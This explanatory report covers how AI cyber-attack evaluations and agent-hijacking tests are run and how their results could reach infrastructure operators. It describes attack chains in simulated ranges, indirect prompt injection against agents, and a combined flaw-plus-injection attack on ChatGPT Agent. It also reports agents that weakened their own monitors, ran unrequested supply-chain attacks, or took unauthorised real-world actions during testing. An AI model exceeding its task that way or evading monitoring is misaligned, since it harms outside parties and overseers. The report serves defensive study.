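# Sharing the results of AI attack tests with governments and the defenders of critical infrastructure

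## Who tests AI agents for attacks, and who defends the infrastructure

AI attack tests measure, under controlled conditions, whether an AI system can carry out a cyberattack and whether an attacker can make one act against its users. Government institutes in the UK and the US run these tests, as do AI developers and a few private evaluators. The findings matter to the organisations that keep electricity, water, hospitals and payments running, because a successful attack on them can hurt people who have never used the model involved. Governments, developers and security specialists disagree about how the findings should reach those organisations.

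### What an agent is, and how evaluators test one

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is an AI model that is given a goal and tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, and takes many steps without a person directing each one. Software around the model gives it the goal, then repeatedly runs the commands it writes and returns the output, sometimes for hours.

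Ghanem helped design tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines advanced models for the British government. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) recalled that many early evaluations, in 2023, were graded question-and-answer sets. Such questions can test a model's knowledge of how a certain software flaw works, but they do not show whether the model, working at a command line, would find that flaw on a running machine, detect that its first attempt had failed and try something else.

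A system-level test covers the model together with its tools, permissions, safeguards and surroundings. A change in any of these can change the score, so a claim that a model can do something is nearly always a claim about that model in one particular set-up. One part of the set-up is how much text an agent may process before the evaluators stop it. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI capped its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) to keep models comparable over time, and acknowledged that the cap understates what they can do. It allowed up to 100 million tokens on its larger simulations, and expected performance to keep improving beyond that.

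Capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to break into a server and retrieve a hidden string of characters, came between the question sets and the large simulations. A program can grade them instantly, which suits evaluators who often get only a short time with a model before its release. But Ghanem listed many shortcomings: most challenges run on Linux alone, every machine on the tiny network is visible to every other, false leads are rare, and hardly any challenge includes the monitoring that a real intruder would have to evade. The challenges are also becoming too easy. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model, made by the US developer Anthropic, had a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

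All of these tests treat the agent as the attacker. Evaluators give it a target and measure how far it gets. An operator (an organisation that runs critical infrastructure, such as a utility, bank or hospital) would not control such an agent, because it would belong to somebody else. The operator can still learn from the tests what attacks its network might face and how fast they might come.

In other tests, the agent is the target. Suppose a hospital lets an agent read incoming email and manage appointments. An attacker sends a message telling the agent to forward patient records to an outside address, and the agent may comply because it can't reliably tell the hospital's instructions from a stranger's. This is called agent hijacking, and evaluators test for it by planting such instructions and counting how often the agent follows them. The hospital can reduce the risk itself by removing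 a permission, requiring a person's approval for certain actions, or buying a different product. The US Department of Energy has opened a platform for related tests on models. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, utilities and grid operators can upload a model, attack it themselves, and compare how easily different models are manipulated or leak information. These tests don't measure how well the same model could attack someone else's network.

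### Inside a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for trying out attacks safely. As Ghanem described it, AISI builds its ranges by running many virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer, on powerful physical servers. The evaluators can then mix operating systems, put firewalls between parts of the network and install software with known flaws. For industrial targets, they may also emulate the small controllers that run machinery, to see whether the agent can affect them.

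Suppose the range represents a fictional water company. The agent starts with a foothold, which is control of one office laptop whose user opened a malicious attachment. It finds an administrator's password in a maintenance script on the laptop, so it now has stolen credentials. It uses the password to open a file server, where it finds a network diagram showing that one engineering workstation can reach both the office network and the pumping stations. The agent moves to that workstation using the same password and opens the control software, where it can switch off the pumps.

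That sequence, from first access to the attacker's final goal, is called an attack chain. None of the steps is unusual. If the company had removed the password from the script or separated the workstation from the office network, the agent would have had to look for another route, and there might not have been one. Knowing where an agent got stuck is therefore more useful to an operator than knowing whether it eventually succeeded.

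AISI built a range of this sort, The Last Ones, around a 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and completed 22 steps on average. AISI reported that by May a newer version of the model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. Another range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. The April version of Mythos Preview failed there because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so AISI cautioned against treating the failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

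In both ranges, the attacker starts with initial access. There are no active defenders, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI acknowledged that these differences make the ranges easier targets than many real networks.

Evaluators usually run safeguards-off tests, which disable the developer's blocks on harmful cyber requests to measure what the model itself can do. Developers add these blocks to their public models partly through training and partly through classifiers, which are separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. With the blocks on, a refusal would show that the block works but not what the model could do without it. Attackers do get past blocks, and in February 2026 AISI published an automated method for breaking even the best-defended systems. Attackers can also use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring.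 In mid-2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

A test result obtained with safeguards off is therefore closer to a forecast of what attackers may soon have than a description of what a paying customer can do today. Such testing also needs careful containment. AISI later disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute explained, according to CyberScoop, that it had allowed internet access on purpose, that the classifiers were off, as was standard in its cyber testing, and that the public does not get models in that condition.

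### The testers

AISI dates from 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and states that it studied more than 30 systems over two years. AISI is not a regulator and does not approve or ban models. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that it tests models by arrangement with their developers and gives them its findings so that they can strengthen their safeguards before wider release.

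Its American counterpart is CAISI, the testing centre for advanced AI within the US standards agency NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to NIST. It has been called CAISSI since October 2026, because the federal government has adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) notes that some experts consider the change more aspirational than accurate. The centre's work is much the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

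Some of CAISI's work is also classified. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing before and after a model's release, including in classified environments. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then (May 2026), and developers often gave it models whose safeguards they had reduced or removed. The British and American institutes sometimes work together, as they did when testing the cyber skills of the open-weight model Kimi K3.

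Developers test their own models too, with access to unreleased versions, internal logs and the safeguards themselves. Because they also sell the models, there is good reason to want independent measurements. Private evaluators supply some of these. Irregular, a security company that specialises in testing AI models, worked with AISI on the research showing that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. Such firms often depend on developers for access, and the terms of that access can limit what they may share with others.

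### The defenders and what they defend

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would quickly endanger lives, public safety or the economy, such as power grids, water supply, hospitals, transport and banking. Governments own only some of it. In the US, private companies own most of the infrastructure, although public bodies supply water to most households and many towns run their own electricity utilities. In the UK, private companies own the electricity networks and the English water companies, while the National Health Service runs most hospitals and Scotland's water remains public. A government that learns something alarming from a test can therefore seldom fix the affected machines itself, and has to persuade or compel the organisation that owns them to do it.

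OT equipment makes this harder. Someone can usually restart an office computer overnight to install a security update, but an OT controller may run a pump that cannot stop until the next planned shutdown. The operator may have bought the hardware decades ago, and the manufacturer may no longer support it. Some older controllers carry out any correctly formed command without checking who sent it. According to the NCSC report covered in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the energy sector still has many legacy systems that were never meant to connect to the internet. The harm can also go beyond the stolen files of an office break-in, because an intruder in the OT network may be able to cut off the water supply.

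The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations on cyber defence. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the NCSC helped to review the security design of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, and published advice alongside the result. ITPro reported that in the year to August 2026 the NCSC also received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, gave support in 337 cases, and alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected break-ins through its Early Warning service. Each organisation's own staff still do the daily work of defence.

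In the US the nearest equivalent is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. It warns operators about threats and software flaws and helps them after an attack, but it has little power to give private companies orders. Binding rules come mostly from sector regulators and vary a lot between sectors. The bulk electricity grid has mandatory cybersecurity standards, while most water systems have much lighter duties.

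Operators also warn each other about threats through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Electricity, health care, water and finance each have one. If a hospital sees a new kind of break-in, its ISAC can tell other hospitals what signs to look for without every victim having to go public. ISACs work best for members with staff who can understand a technical warning and act on it, which a small rural utility may not have.

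### The gap between them

No single body passes findings from the testers to the operators of the exposed systems. In Britain, AISI tracks AI progress to inform how governments prepare, and then works with bodies such as the NCSC, which publish advice to businesses. A finding has usually become general guidance by the time it reaches a water company. In the US, CAISI lists the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies among its partners for evaluations. It can therefore reach CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, but an operator still has to wait for an agency to pass the finding on.

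*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a US House subcommittee, describes a private channel for developers run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Meserole directs. The Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) use it to share information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. Meserole argued that the channel complements the ISACs. It may, but it connects developers to one another and not to the operators who make up most of the ISACs' membership. He said that small, under-resourced operators in water, energy, health care and local government have the most to lose if the two are poorly connected. Skilled attackers may once have thought these operators not worth the effort, but automation is likely to change that.

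Four main proposals aim to close the gap. Testers could publish their results with practical advice, which would reach every defender but also every attacker. Government could test models itself before release and restrict the sensitive details to cleared officials while agencies prepare. Developers could brief chosen defenders first, so they can find and fix weaknesses before the model becomes widely available. Or developers, government and operators could build a standing exchange, such as the AI-ISAC planned in the US, and routinely share findings through it.

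## What a test of an attacking agent must report to be useful

Under each of the four proposals, testers would share their results with defenders, but a result can be anything from one sentence to a log of two days of an agent's work. How much testers share matters about as much as who receives it. The details that would help a hospital most, such as the exact weakness an agent used, would often help an attacker too.

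### Four levels of detail

The main result is how many of the agent's attempts reached the goal. Evaluators often also report how long a run took and how much it cost. They can usually publish all of this without teaching anyone how to carry out an attack.

Evaluators should report the test conditions, which are the features of the set-up that could have changed the outcome. These include the access the agent had at the start, the defences it faced, how much time and text it was allowed, and whether the developer's safeguards were on. Evaluators should also give the exact model version and the test dates, because developers often revise their models and safeguards.

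The run record logs, step by step, the commands an agent gave in one test run, the responses it received, the routes it abandoned and any alarms it set off. It shouldn't rest on the agent's own account. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, points out that agents have weakened their own monitors in the past. The executive wants the systems an agent acts on to keep their own logs, out of its reach, and wants investigators to treat the agent's description of its actions as a claim rather than as evidence. The advice is for companies that use agents, but it applies equally to evaluators.

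Specific flaws are the weaknesses that the agent found and used. Some exist only in the test network, such as a setting that its engineers chose carelessly. Others may be in commercial software that thousands of companies run. The normal practice for these is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the software maker privately and publishing the flaw once a fix exists or a deadline has passed.

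| Level of detail | What a government can decide | What an operator can decide | What a developer can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Whether to warn the public, and whether to ask the developer to delay a release | Whether to bring forward its next risk review | Whether the model needs stronger safeguards or a smaller launch |
| Test conditions | Which sectors the warning concerns, and how urgent it is | Whether its own network resembles the one in the test | Whether existing safeguards address the risk, or need a test of their own |
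| Run record | Which defences to require or pay for | What to disconnect, and which alarms to add | Which patterns of use its monitoring should look for |
| Specific flaws | Which patching orders to issue, and how soon | Which machines to fix or take offline first | Whom to alert, and whether to restrict access until a fix exists |

The first two levels are enough for many government decisions. A minister deciding whether to issue a warning, for example, doesn't need the agent's commands. An order to patch a flaw requires more than these levels, because it must name the flaw. In the US, CISA can give such orders to civilian federal agencies.

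A high success rate may persuade an operator's board to spend money on security, but an engineer can't use it to reconfigure a firewall. The engineer needs the run record, or at least a summary that identifies the kind of weakness at each step. The summary needn't contain working attack commands. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, already gives security staff a common vocabulary for describing steps at this level of detail.

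### The Zero Energy test

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December, shows how much the first two levels can convey. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its three parts are for ordinary corporate work, managing the computers, and research and development. According to Help Net Security, which drew on AISI's technical report, each part has its own installation of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to control who can log in to what. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, and encryption or digital signatures protect internal traffic. The defences also include single sign-on and endpoint protection, software that watches individual computers for malicious activity.

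AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, explained that AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak path for the agent to find, but the builders of Zero Energy planted none. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reported at second hand that the NCSC's reviewers had not found a complete route to the goal either.

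The agent started on a single attacking computer with a connection to the network but no username or password for it. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network, and prove it by recovering the hash, or stored scrambled form, of the password for that part's built-in administrator account. AISI gave it only this objective. The successful agents formed hypotheses about how the defended services worked, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reported that AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

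AISI tested three models, all from OpenAI:

| Model | Runs in which it reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both Astra models cost roughly $10 to $11 per hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. Under the 2.5 million token cap that AISI uses for its shorter tasks, such a run would have ended after about 3% of those tokens, and the model might have appeared unable to do the job. A success rate therefore means little unless the report also gives the token budget.

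Much of the press led with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gave that run's time, as did the headlines of Constantin and Diario TI. The median run took nearly three times as long. The median is the better guide to the model's usual performance, but a defender deciding how quickly staff must respond should look at the fastest run, because an attacker can start several agents at once and needs only one to succeed. AISI must have run several at once itself, because its 12 runs add up to more hours than there were in the four days of testing, from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs at the median cost would come to about $2,000, and a dozen agents inside a real network would probably set off more alarms than one.

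For governments, the most useful part of the headline result may be that it surprised the people who built the range. Engadget reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. A warning system that relied on AISI to predict such capabilities a year ahead would have failed here. The developer, OpenAI, had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, a level in its own safety framework, when it launched the model in mid-November. AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models, according to Constantin.

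### What 12 successes in 12 runs establish

A perfect score over 12 runs doesn't mean that the agent would succeed every time. If the runs are independent and the agent has a 90% chance of success in each, it would succeed in all 12 about 28% of the time (0.9^12), so a perfect score doesn't rule out a 90% success rate. If its chance were 70%, it would succeed in all 12 only about 1.4% of the time.

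Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%. The lowest value of *p* that still gives a perfect score 5% of the time satisfies

*p*¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound, so the 12 successes are good evidence that the agent's true success rate in this test is at least about 78%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11, the same calculation gives about 76%. Mathur noted in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a further run of that model. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower the bound to about 66%. Leaving it out seems right given the cause, but readers can judge that only because AISI disclosed the run.

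An agent that fails 12 times out of 12 could still have a true success rate as high as 22%, and an attacker with a few thousand dollars can keep trying. Operators should therefore not treat all-zero results, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's, as proof that a model is harmless.

These bounds apply only to this range in this configuration. The 12 runs sample the different choices an agent might make when it attacks the same network repeatedly. An operator who wants to know what share of real companies the agent could break into therefore has results from only one network.

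### Limits on the result

The limit that is hardest to interpret comes from a wrong setting in the range's router, which AISI's review had missed. It let the agents reach internal servers from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The agents still had no login credentials, but AISI acknowledged, in a passage that Mathur quoted, that they had in effect started "from a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore measured what they could do once past the outer boundary, and provided little evidence about how well that boundary would have held.

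The fault was in the range rather than in any one model's set-up, so GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. The mistake therefore probably doesn't explain the difference between the models. But it weakens the comparison with AISI's forecast, which predicted how long a network with a working boundary would last. For the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. Operators would benefit from both results. If most outside runs failed and most inside runs succeeded, a company could justify spending more on its boundary, although it would still need a plan for attackers who got inside, such as through a malicious email attachment.

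The defences were also incomplete. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, which AISI's earlier ranges lacked, but like them it had no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly in a network of virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, makes login secrets in a computer's memory harder to steal. The agent's goal was to recover a login secret, so turning off Credential Guard could matter a lot. But Windows also keeps such secrets elsewhere, so the protection might have stopped the agents, slowed them down or made no difference. Finding out would require the run records or a repeat of the test with Credential Guard on.

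The range differed from an ordinary company's network in several other ways. The machines had only the security updates issued before September 2026, although GPT-6.2 Astra was tested in November. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, a setup AISI considered unusual today, according to Help Net Security. It had no cloud services, real users or old systems. Real users and old systems would give an attacker more weaknesses to exploit, but a cloud provider's security tools might catch an intruder that this network's defences missed. The agent also had only to recover one password hash, not to copy the research, hide its presence or shut anything down.

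AISI ran the tests without internet access, so the agents could not look anything up or download tools. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might also have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quoted AISI's advice to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a description of the models' skill, but they might succeed less often against a real company, where somebody could notice them and disconnect the machine they were using. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC similarly warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

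Finally, the cyber safeguards were off, so a government deciding how worried to be about the public version of a model also needs to know how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that, in the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but nobody can combine the refusal rate with AISI's success rate to estimate how often an attack would work through the public product, because a method that gets past the safeguards once may work for the rest of the attack, or OpenAI's monitoring may catch the account halfway. To find out, evaluators would have to run the same range again with the safeguards on and report both results.

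People also tend to drop the conditions of a result when they repeat it. Mathur was careful about the set-up error but described Zero Energy as a "small, weakly defended company network", which is how AISI had described The Last Ones, its easier range. A security manager who relied on that description might conclude that only neglected networks were in danger. Evaluators can make this less likely by putting the main conditions in the same sentence as the score. For Zero Energy, that sentence might read: "GPT-6.2 Astra reached its goal in all 12 runs against a hardened network, with safeguards off, no security team responding, and a better starting position than we intended."

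### What a utility would still need to know

A security manager at an electricity company who has read everything above knows that the threat is growing and that an agent can find its own way through a network that specialists tried to secure. But she still can't tell which of her own machines to work on first.

She would want to know which control would have stopped the attack chain. Evaluators can find out by changing one thing in the range, such as turning on Credential Guard, and running the test again. If they ran 12 attempts on each version of the network and none failed on the original, at least four would have to fail on the changed network before luck became an unlikely explanation. (If the control made no difference, there would be only about a 5% chance that all four failures were on the changed network.) Twelve more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 in model usage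 at the median price, plus servers and staff time, which is a small addition to a range that took five months to build. Evaluators should also report how long each attack took, because a control that doubles that time can be worth having even if the agent eventually succeeds.

*AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test* (Lagonsin, 2026) relays an account of the test from the security company Zero Networks. The model gained administrator access to a machine that the testers had deliberately exposed and extracted login credentials from it. It then tried repeatedly but failed to get into any system protected by microsegmentation, which divides a network so finely that each machine can open only the connections it needs. An engineer can act on this result because it identifies a control and the point in the attack where that control worked. But Zero Networks sells this kind of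 product, so an operator should ask for the number of runs, the agent's budget and the configuration details before buying anything. It would also help to know whether microsegmentation suits older industrial equipment, which often needs undocumented connections.

She would also need to know what would have raised an alarm, and when, because good defences on paper don't guarantee that anyone notices an intruder. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) described exercises in which CISA's red teams, who attack organisations to test them, took over the central account systems of two infrastructure operators. Only one operator's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Both networks were open to compromise, but that operator learned that its staff could catch an intruder early, while the other had to find out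 why its alarms hadn't gone off or why nobody had acted on them.

Evaluators could provide something similar for agents by recording every alert in a range, even when nobody responds. If the first serious alert came three hours into each run, a security team would have about 12 hours to react to a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra, but little more than two hours to react to the fastest. A utility with staff on duty around the clock might react in time to the fastest run, but one whose only security specialist works office hours would need an automatic way to isolate a machine. Diario TI reported that the NCSC expected attacks of this kind to be detectable, provided that defenders reacted in time. Zero Energy did not test whether defenders would react in time, or whether an agent told to avoid detection could do so. Even a full list of its alerts would therefore describe an attacker that had little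 reason to hide.

The report should also cover whether the agent could have reached the OT network. At an electricity company, an attack that stays in the office network may be expensive, while one that reaches the OT network may cause a blackout. Zero Energy doesn't test this because its fictional company does research and has no such equipment. Where a range does include OT, evaluators should say whether the agent reached it, through which kind of connection, and whether it could then only read measurements or also give commands. They should report failures just as precisely, because an agent that never affected the equipment may have met a barrier, run out of budget or, like Mythos Preview in Cooling Tower, got stuck in the office network.

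The security manager can work out part of the answer herself if she gets even a short summary of the run records. If the summary shows that the agents relied on the accounts administrators use to manage other machines, she can check whether any account like that also gives access to the control room. She can't learn from a success rate which accounts the agents used.

### Attacks that nobody requested

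In Zero Energy, AISI instructed the agents to break in. The result is evidence of what they can do for an attacker, but the test did not measure what they might do when an ordinary user has not asked for an attack. An operator considering using such an agent needs to know both.

In September 2026, AISI reported separately on simulations in which agents sometimes carried out supply-chain attacks that were not part of their task. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with something that others trust and install, such as shared software, to reach their systems. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. OpenAI's classifiers for cyber misuse were off, and no real system was at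 risk.

The 29.2% rate applies to the situations AISI built, and it would be a mistake to expect the same rate when a utility asks the agent to tidy up a spreadsheet. The figures count only completed attacks, so a model that tries to attack and fails gets the same result as one that never tries. Some of the more than fourfold gap between the models could therefore come from GPT-6 Astra's greater skill rather than a greater readiness to go beyond its task. Evaluators can separate the two by reporting attempts as well as successes. They should also report what the agent's instructions permitted and whether it had reason to believe the targets were simulated.

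That last condition has already mattered outside the laboratory. Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar. The Mitiga executive counted over 80, though his company has a commercial interest in the problem. About half of the cases affected an outside party. In Anthropic's incidents, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. An agent that acts recklessly because it believes it is in a simulation can cause real damage if that belief is wrong.

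An operator can restrict its own agent, but its only protection against an attacker's agent is its network defences. If a test report gives a single "cyber risk" score for both cases, the operator cannot tell whether to tighten the restrictions or strengthen the defences.

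## What tests of hijacked agents tell the organisations that deploy them

An operator can't restrict its agent sensibly without knowing what an outsider could make it do. Hijacking tests are meant to measure this, but the tested agent is rarely set up like the one the operator has bought.

### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, happens when an agent mistakes a stranger's text for its owner's orders. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, traces the problem to the model receiving both as a single stream of text. Developers train models to rank their owner's instructions above any text in a document, which makes hijacking rarer but doesn't rule it out. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*, OpenAI expects hijacking to remain a long-term problem.

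The harm a hijacked agent can do depends on its permissions. At an electricity company, a hijacked agent that only summarises email might leave out an urgent warning. One with access to the maintenance system might postpone a transformer inspection, and one that can send commands to OT might switch equipment off. The attacker needs no password, because the agent already has access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote together, gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took the actions.

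### Counting successes

A hijacking test pairs a legitimate task, such as summarising the day's email, with an injected one, such as sending a file to an outside address. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the injected task. Evaluators should also report how often the agent completed the legitimate task, because an agent that refuses to open any email is safe from this attack but cannot do the work it was given.

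CAISI ran its tests in AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, workplace messaging and banking. The agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, then one of the best models at resisting hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others, and the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings. Both figures are out of date, since Anthropic has replaced the model several times, but the gap between them is a good reason to distrust a low success rate measured only with old attacks.

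CAISI also examined the success rate of each injected task separately. The five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, succeeded 57% of the time on average. Running a malicious program succeeded more often than average, and stealing files less often. An operator needs these separate figures because a harmless email and a malicious program count equally in the average.

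Attackers can also try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time and attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

To keep that probability below 5%, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%.

However, attempts may not be independent. An average success rate of 2% could describe an attack that always works in 2 situations out of 100 and never works in the other 98, in which case repeating it in the same situation would not improve its chance of success. CAISI's results appear to fall between that case and full independence. When it tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas 25 independent attempts at 57% would have made success almost certain. Some combinations of attack and task evidently kept failing. A real attacker would probably change the text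 after each failure, which could raise the probability of success above the figure calculated for independent attempts, while an operator that noticed the early failures and blocked the sender would lower it.

### Public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs competitions in which members of the public try to hijack agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) built a test set of 4,700 attacks from one of these competitions, covering 44 settings in which companies might use agents. Most of the 19 models tested broke their rules in nearly every setting within 10 to 100 attack queries.

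AISI and several developers sponsored the newest large competition, which ran for three weeks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. In most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it.

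Every model failed at least once. The most and least resistant compare as follows:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action, concealed or not | 1–3% | About 16% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate when researchers reran attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

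The second row may matter more to an operator than the headline rate in the first. If an agent wrongly stops a pump, the water stops whether or not the agent's reply mentions it. Concealment matters too, because staff who read only the reply would not learn that the pump had stopped.

The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways, because they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would have to guess or investigate. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks on a single turn of conversation. They did not study attacks that build up over several turns, and most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the bound may not hold for an agent that works for hours. The co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the ranking. The close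 results should therefore be read with some caution, though Meta's entry was among the weaker ones.

Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An operator therefore can't assume that an attacker needs to know which model it uses, and the same text may hijack agents from different developers.

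The organisers divided the results by level of detail. Everyone can read the success rates and test conditions. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and AISI and CAISI received everything. Gray Swan also published the test software and 95 attacks that had worked on one open-weight model but on no closed one, and offers to run the full set. An operator with specialist staff could use that offer. For others, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests using such comparisons when choosing a model. It adds that, in separate tests, CAISI found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek easier to hijack than leading American ones.

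### The ChatGPT Agent case

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to look for flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and uses a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account. CAISI, which has a voluntary agreement with OpenAI, used early access to study how the product worked, then attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. At first they seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them, but CAISI got past those protections by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

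CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI said CAISI had initially thought the flaws were unexploitable, while CyberScoop said OpenAI's engineers had. OpenAI had firsthand knowledge, but it also had a reputation to protect. If its engineers did dismiss the flaws, the case for outside testing is stronger.

AISI's work on the same product dealt with biological misuse rather than hijacking. From May 2025, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

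OpenAI made all this public on 12 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) followed on 25 September. It gives no technical detail and refers readers to the companies' own posts. Neither announcement mentions any notice to customers when CAISI found the flaws, the dates on which customers were exposed, or a search for earlier misuse. Waiting until after the fix to publish was sensible, and because OpenAI runs the product itself, customers presumably had nothing to install. But a company whose staff had used the agent while logged in to a supplier's website might have wanted to check that account for strange activity. It would have needed to know the dates and the kind of access involved, and those details would have been of little use to attackers after the fix.

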